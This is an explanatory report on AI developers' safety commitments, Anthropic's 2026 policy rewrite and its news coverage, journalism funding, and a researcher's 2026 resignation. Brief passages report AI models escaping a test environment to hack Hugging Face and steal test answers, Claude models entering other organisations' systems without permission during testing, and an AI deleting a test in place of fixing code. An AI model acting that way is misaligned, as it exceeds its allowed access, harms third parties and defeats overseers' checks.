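# How News, Satire and Campaigns Shape Public Understanding of AI Safety Disputes

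## AI developers' safety promises and who disputes them

Disputes over AI safety are public arguments about whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems are doing enough to stop those systems from causing serious harm. They often start with a company's promise. Critics reply that the promise is too weak or that the company has broken it, and reporters, comedians and campaigners bring the argument to the wider public.

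AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious damage, whether because someone misuses them or because they go wrong on their own. One part of that work is alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. For example, if an engineer asks an AI system to make a failing software test pass, the system could repair the program, as the engineer intended, or it could delete the test. Researchers worry about the same gap between instruction and intent in systems that work unattended for hours with access to other people's computers.

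An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable models of the day, which people in the field call "frontier" models. A model is the program behind a product such as a chatbot. The best known developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

A safety commitment is a public promise by a developer about how it will test, limit or halt its AI systems. Most of these promises are voluntary because few laws require them. The United States, home to most of the leading labs, still has no comprehensive federal AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate on a December panel all doubted that Congress would pass one soon. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on severe risks, was still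 waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Three kinds of commitment

The first big set of promises dates from 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists eight commitments. The companies would

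- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
- help outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- study harms to society such as bias and loss of privacy;
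- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a bridge to government action. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank welcomed a first step but wanted binding rules to follow.

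The second set of promises, made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, was narrower and more specific. Sixteen companies signed, including China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

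On paper, that is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and largely judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Four major developers had already agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, to open their systems to testing before release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

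The third kind of commitment is the frameworks themselves, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They mostly set conditional rules. A company tests a model for some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a set level, the company must have a matching safeguard in place, and without one it should hold the model back. Three early frameworks all included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

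*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers concede that this is a harsh standard for a young industry, so comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A developer that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. Vague wording was much of the problem. On big decisions such as pausing development, most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a company has broken a promise. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy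 in 2026.

Some of these documents now have legal weight. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework. They risk fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. New York's version starts on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly outside audits, but most of the duties there begin only in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) writes that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims.

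The newest national promise is again voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Nobody announced any means of enforcement. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

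### Did the companies keep the 2023 promises?

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their voluntary AI commitments. Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

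The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, whether the average score is 17%, as in the paper's abstract, or 23%, as in its results section. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, a data-analysis firm, which has full marks for weight security in the results table, although the researchers elsewhere list it among eleven companies that scored zero. Changing that entry to zero lowers the average from 23% to 17%.

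A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. This matters a lot for the security of model weights, because companies have good reason to keep their protections against theft secret. Some high scores also call for caution. Marking AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and received those points automatically. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also have a marketing reason to publish that information.

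Some of the vagueness came from the promises themselves. It is unclear, for example, what a company would have to do to satisfy a promise to "protect children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They also found that companies assessed themselves generously. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. The scores stop at December 2024 and do not show how the same companies behave now, but the promises are still difficult to check.

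### The parties

Four broad groups argue over these promises.

One group fears existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its strongest argument is that companies are racing to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that a failure might be irreversible. Some in this group want governments to override the companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

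Critics who stress present harms focus on damage that AI already does, or that many people believe it does. They can argue that people are losing money, work and privacy to AI today, and that lawmakers who dwell on a hypothetical catastrophe neglect victims they could help now. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that rights activists were warning about fake news and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) around the time of the summit. More recently, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, named children's online safety and fraud as well as deepfakes, and Alan Butler, the privacy advocate, said voters increasingly connect AI with surveillance and data centres.

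Other people think the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving. Their strongest argument is that nobody has shown how existing systems would lead to catastrophe, while a company that predicts one looks both powerful and responsible while giving up little. They accuse companies of marketing and "safety-washing", as do many people who fear AI. The first part of their argument became harder to defend in 2026, when Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. These incidents are far from human extinction, but they show that the risk of a model breaking into a company's computers is no longer hypothetical.

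The developers' strongest argument is that somebody will build powerful AI regardless, so careful companies should be at the front, working under commitments they can revise as they learn. They differ on what being careful means. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been among the most outspoken advocates of a slower pace, and spoke of "very real risks" on the day of the September accord. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the same day that innovation and safety do not conflict. Sam Altman said OpenAI, which had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, was pacing itself and sometimes chose not to train a model.

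These examples suggest that the groups overlap. Amodei runs a lab but talks much like its critics. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded to the accord by calling for legal liability and an end to the race between labs, which could satisfy either set of critics. The Illinois law had support from both safety advocates and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

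### Why most people hear about it second-hand

Few people will read a safety framework. The documents are technical and hedged, and specialists needed 65 criteria to work out what twelve of them committed companies to. The facts that would settle a dispute are also usually available only inside the company. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI staff worried about the security of the company's models months before one of the models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the public learned of their concerns because The New York Times saw company emails. Companies have done little to inform the public. Wang and colleagues gave no company the point for the 2023 indicator on supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology.

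*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of mostly American and British surveys, found that awareness of AI varied widely and that trust in technology companies to govern themselves was low to middling. So people rely on go-betweens, and three terms help describe what those go-betweens do.

A frame is the choice of what an account stresses and leaves out, which suggests what the problem is and who is to blame. News coverage framed the September accord in different ways. NPR's headline described the companies as agreeing to "self-police", while Duball's described their commitments as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All of these fit the event, but someone who saw only NPR's headline might conclude that the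 companies answer to no one, and someone who saw only Duball's might conclude that they had restricted their own freedom to act.

Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, which is different from what they believe about it. A voter can be quite sure that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate based on rent prices. A month of headlines about hacking might make AI a higher priority for that voter without changing the belief.

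The messenger effect is how much a speaker's identity affects whether people believe a message. For example, a protester, a rival company's chief executive and an engineer who has just resigned from an AI lab might all say that the lab's new model is not ready for release. A listener might dismiss the protester, suspect the rival's motives and believe the engineer.

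## How news reports frame a safety promise

Researchers study how the news frames a subject through content analysis, in which they collect a large set of articles, sort the text into categories by fixed rules, and count the results. This works well for identifying an article's topic, such as jobs or fraud, but less well for identifying its frame, because two articles on the same topic can blame different people. It also can't show how readers react, which researchers need experiments to learn.

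### Which AI risks get the most coverage

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for 40 AI keywords and got 921,057 links. Removing press-release sites and news aggregators left 178,172. They could download only 31,252 of those articles because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

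OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out articles that reported an effect of AI on people or society, summarised each harmful effect, and put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The researchers sorted 300 harms by hand to check the model, which scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

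The largest category overall was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes inequality and damage to the economy, culture and environment. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, came second. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each type of harm. One article can count in several columns.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
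|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Misuse got the most attention in four of the six countries, but not in the United States. Over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency got the least attention, at 9.3% of articles overall.

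The category closest to the disputes in this report, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 20.0% of American articles, 21.4% of Israeli ones, and less elsewhere. It includes chatbots that give bad answers or have guardrails that break easily, as well as human extinction. The share about extinction must therefore be smaller, but Allaham and colleagues did not publish separate counts that would show how much smaller.

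The researchers also compared the American articles by their outlets' political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones, and discrimination appeared in 36.1% and 24.9%. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared less often in right-leaning outlets (25.7%) than in left-leaning ones (36.7%).

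Left- and right-leaning outlets often made opposite complaints under the same label. Under "discrimination", right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. On system safety, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable products, while right-leaning ones described extinction or loss of control. Allaham and colleagues offer these as examples and did not count them, so the examples don't establish that right-leaning outlets cover extinction more often. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles were from right-leaning outlets. The earlier British research they review is mixed. A 2018 study found a left-right split in coverage, but a later study of headlines found no strong split.

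The missing paywalled articles are a bigger problem for studying safety disputes, because subscription newspapers do a lot of the original reporting on AI companies. The sample also ends well before the disputes of 2026.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for frames more directly. They analysed 371,312 articles from English-language newspapers (January 2018 to June 2024) and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts (January 2018 to April 2023). From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "chatbot", about 84 words on average. They then used software to group words that appear in similar contexts. One group from Twitter contained "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", which the researchers labelled existential risk. The newspaper text focused relatively more on the components of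 AI, such as smart-home devices, and the tweets focused more on social issues, such as European law.

The study also drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 interviewees, all recruited through LinkedIn events. One researcher coded all the transcripts. Three debates kept coming up: how developers should build AI, whether AI is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. People who engaged with the moral questions mostly stressed either the benefits or the risks, seldom both.

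Anthis and colleagues therefore warn people who want AI to slow down that a message like "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can easily lose its call for regulation and become an advertisement for investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners against building such systems, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. They state that they did not measure whether frames have any effect.

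Neither study compares a single promise in a company document with the news coverage of it. Such a comparison is possible for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote on 24 February 2026, because the old and new texts are both public.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and in 2026

The first version of the policy, from Anthropic (2023), sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models available at the time, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Each level had its own security measures and conditions for release.

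Anthropic would test a model whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test suggested that the model was close to the next level and the safeguards for that level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. In the key sentence, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

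Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company could also imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Even so, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the whole policy unilaterally.

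The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also gave Anthropic more room to depart from that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary reader would not have guessed this from the opening.

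The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the old promise into the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, listed in separate columns of a table. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. At higher levels of danger, the demanding standards are mostly in the industry column, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

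Two new kinds of document partly fill the gap. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets out public goals, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. These reports need review by outside experts only in some circumstances.

An appendix still contains two promises to delay. Under the first, if Anthropic has a very capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the second, if all competitors with similarly capable models can show strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The second promise resembles a conditional pause, in which a developer promises to stop if the other major developers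 credibly stop too, but it depends on rivals' safeguards rather than on whether they stop. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close in capability and some are careless.

### From the announcement to the headlines

In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) framed the change as a lesson learned. It listed the old policy's achievements, including better filters against requests for help with biological weapons and the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It then gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned towards competition and growth, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

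The announcement is candid in places, but it never uses the word "pause". A reader could finish it knowing about roadmaps, risk reports and a "structural challenge" without learning that the most notable part of the 2023 policy was gone.

In an exclusive interview, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Other outlets picked up both remarks. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* printed both, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* based its headline on the second. Futurism used the first to suggest that Anthropic might be following the same path as OpenAI, the company its founders had left.

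Other outlets chose different verbs for their headlines. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* was the mildest, although its first sentence said the company had dropped its pledge to pause. CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, had a harsher headline but opens by describing the company as "loosening" its core principle. Other newsrooms republished the story with "ditches" in the headline, as in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026).

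At the time of the policy change, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until Friday 27 February to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the change as coming "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", and CNN and NDTV also mentioned the government in their headlines.

| Outlet | What Anthropic did | Context or reason in the headline |
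|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Eadicicco (CNN) | "ditches its core safety promise" | A fight with the Pentagon |
| NDTV | "drops its core safety pledge" | A deadline from the US government |
| Engadget | "weakens its safety pledge" | Pentagon pressure |
| PC Gamer | "ditches" a promise to pause | Rivals "blazing ahead" |
| Semafor | "eases AI safety restrictions" | Avoiding a slowdown |

A reader who saw only the top three rows would probably conclude that the government had pressured Anthropic, while one who saw only the bottom two would blame competition.

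### Did Anthropic drop its pledge?

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause when its safeguards fell behind, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The 2026 policy has no general commitment of that kind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, agrees that this is the biggest change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of the new policy, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments. Anthropic did a good deal to create that impression, and the 2023 wording supports critics who felt misled.

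The phrase "dropped its safety pledge" is only partly accurate if a report doesn't mention the pause. It suggests that protections were removed, but none were. Williams and Freund stress that the existing safeguards stayed in place and that Anthropic weakened its promise of stronger ones later. So Engadget was wrong to write that Anthropic was modifying the policy "to lower safety guardrails", and Semafor's milder "eases restrictions" has a similar problem.

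Several outlets also made the old promise sound stronger than it had been. NDTV, Futurism and Engadget all wrote that Anthropic had promised not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety. The 2023 policy required specific safeguards and tough testing at each level, and it warned that it was generally not yet possible to obtain good evidence of a model's safety. The exaggeration makes the story more dramatic, because giving up a guarantee is a bigger retreat than giving up a rule about pausing. PC Gamer more usefully quoted the original wording, but then told readers to expect updates to a "Frontier Safety Framework", which is the name of Google DeepMind's policy.

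The coverage is weakest where it links Anthropic's policy change to the Pentagon dispute. Reporters had good reason to mention both, since they happened in the same week, but Hegseth's demand concerned what the military could do with Claude, while the policy change concerned when Anthropic would stop building stronger models. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei rejected the final demand 24 hours before the deadline, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede". If the new policy was a concession, it gained Anthropic nothing, because the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk on 5 March, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported.

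Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates one of the new goals to 19 February, five days before the announcement, so at least part of the rewrite was ready before the week of the ultimatum. This is only weak evidence against the military explanation, since the pressure could have begun earlier. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also rejected that explanation in a CNN interview summarised in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, but he thought the reason was confidence in the product, which is not the reason Anthropic gave. Competition best fits the company's own account and Kaplan's remarks, though both come from Anthropic.

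The change also did not mean that Anthropic would never hold a model back. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Eadicicco, a CNN reporter, had co-written the "ditches" story nine months earlier. Critics can fairly reply that a pause on release need not stop training, and that the pause was voluntary, so the company could choose not to pause in future.

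### How one analysis changed its mind

The Center for AI Safety called the February change the removal of a core safety commitment, much as the headlines had. Williams and Freund's first reaction was also "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. In their view, breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have shown that a leading company considered the danger serious. They thought a Risk Report in which the company judges the danger too high but defends going ahead anyway would not have the same effect.

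Williams and Freund grew more positive after considering Anthropic's alternatives. It could have honoured the promise, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exit in the footnote, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that the promise was unrealistic and offer more openness in exchange. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

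The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a halt. Separating the assessment of danger from the duty to stop might make the assessment more honest.

That argument is more persuasive about honesty than about safety. A promise that a company is unlikely to keep may still slow the company down, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund recognise this, and they still have several worries despite changing their minds. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding any transparency. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, and that it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work. Finally, they note that the company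 still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

In the Roadmap, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat the outsiders it pays to look for them. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and announced this on 19 October. The evidence was a comparison between an automated system and the company's public programmes for biological weapons filters. Unlike many safety commitments, the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but the announcement of success came from Anthropic itself.

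Headlines also described only one version of a policy that kept changing. Anthropic had issued four further revisions by July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A reader who learned the policy's contents in February may have had outdated information by April.

### The missing word in OpenAI's mission

A shorter dispute concerned the disappearance of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. American nonprofits state their mission on their annual tax returns. On its return for 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. On its return for 2024, it shortened this to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, drew attention to the change in The Conversation early in 2026.

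OpenAI did remove "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return, but the shorter wording was not new. The charter it published in 2018 used almost the same words and went on to discuss safety at some length. Reports of the removal can therefore mislead readers into thinking that the company had just rewritten its public mission. The removal of "safely" makes a better headline, but the clause about financial return was also cut. That was arguably the more important change, because OpenAI was turning its business arm into a company with conventional shareholders.

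Both cases show why reporters like changes in wording. Anyone can compare two documents without help from inside the company. The comparison proves that the text changed, but not why it changed or whether the company now behaves differently.

### Where reporters get their facts

To answer those questions reporters usually need a source inside the company, and each kind of source affects the story in its own way.

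In an exclusive, a company talks to one outlet first. The outlet gets a story nobody else has, and the company gets its reasons into the account that other outlets will copy. That happened in February, when Kaplan's explanation appeared in report after report, including unfriendly ones. But Anthropic did not control the verbs reporters used to describe its decision, and the interview meant to explain that decision also gave critics their best quotation. TIME had also had early access before. On the day Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025, the magazine briefly published an article about the model before Anthropic had announced it, then withdrew and republished the article. The first version already included quotes from Kaplan. Somebody probably made a mistake with an embargo, which is an agreement to hold a story until a set time.

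When ten outlets repeat one interview or republish one CNN story, readers see wide agreement where there was only one piece of reporting. Researchers who count articles in a content analysis can make the same mistake.

Leaks work differently because the company has not chosen what comes out. One example is the emails The New York Times obtained, in which OpenAI staff worried about the security of its models. Leaks can show that managers knew of a problem they had not disclosed. But the leaker also chooses what to release, and outsiders usually can't check whether a few alarming messages came from a long discussion that ended sensibly.

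Former employees can explain what documents meant and how decisions were made, and they often speak with more authority than an outside critic, as in the coverage of an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026. But their knowledge becomes outdated, and they may have a grievance or a new employer. Contracts can also prevent them from speaking. In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. If a company makes no such promise, silence from its former staff is weak evidence that the company has no safety problems.

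### Who pays for AI journalism

Investigating an AI company takes time and technical knowledge, and many newsrooms are short of both. Philanthropists have funded organizations that help, the best known of which is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters, pays for fellowships in established newsrooms and gives grants for individual projects. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Both have spent heavily on reducing existential risk.

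The argument for this money is that without it there would often be no reporting. AI companies have large communications teams, and a reporter who covers five subjects will struggle to challenge them. Nonprofits also commonly fund journalism in other fields, such as health and climate. Tarbell says that its funders have no say over what its fellows write, and the host newsroom's editors still decide what to publish.

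Critics answer that a funder can influence the news without editing stories. Paying for more reporters on a subject leads to more stories about it, and choosing which reporters to train can favour people who already find catastrophic risk plausible. Critics who stress present harms expect those harms to get less coverage, while those who think the warnings are exaggerated worry that readers will mistake a campaign for independent news. Open Philanthropy also has ties to Anthropic. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the company, and Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before leading the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

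The content analyses give some reason to doubt the strongest version of the charge, that philanthropy has filled the news with talk of extinction. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, socioeconomic harm and misuse were far more common than system safety in the United States, even though the system safety category includes ordinary product failures. This evidence is weak because the sample left out paywalled articles and ended in October 2024, and nobody compared funded reporters with unfunded ones. The obvious test would be to match funded fellows with unfunded colleagues on the same beat.

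Disclosure is easy to justify, because a line under an article naming who paid for the reporter's post costs nothing and lets readers judge for themselves. It would not reveal every influence, because organisations on several sides also try to shape the discussion directly. In early 2026 Anthropic gave US$20 million to Public First Action, a political group that promotes AI safeguards and education, according to CP24. The Center for AI Safety was advertising for an editor to help "shape how the world understands this fast-moving field".

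## How one researcher's resignation became mass news in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher with no public profile, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Within a week, US senators, the actor Matt Damon, the heads of the largest AI developers and President Trump had all joined the argument over his warning. Employees had been leaving AI companies over safety for years, but most of their warnings had stayed inside the industry, and better-known people had already said most of what Coxon said.

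### The summer before

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, reported an intrusion on 16 July (Ingram, *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*). OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to steal the test answers. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed, and wrote that developers had long expected something like it.

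The news caused no general alarm. In late July, Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Staff at the labs reacted more strongly. That month, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Insider.gr's Greek news report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories. The letter was carefully worded, saying that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks.

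In late August, METR published a 91-page investigation of the break-in. Platformer described the first shocked messages spreading on social media within hours. Coxon resigned less than two weeks later.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time. He had already arranged an exclusive story in The Wall Street Journal, according to Lambert's *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed him the same day, according to a later Journal article that Hindustan Times republished.

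Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the full thread. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years in total, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He said the people building it earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff sound calmer in the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

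He also expressed some hope, writing that the Hugging Face attack had made slowdown agreements between American labs more viable. But he added that preventing a global race might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by urging other lab researchers to "call for different conditions".

Coxon's thread contained no secret document and no accusation that Anthropic had broken a particular safety commitment. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. A Greek summary of the Journal's first report, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but no longer believed any company could build such systems responsibly without government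 intervention or a coordinated slowdown. The word "whistleblower" in the Axios headline is therefore a little misleading, because Coxon was making an argument and his evidence was mostly what his colleagues believed.

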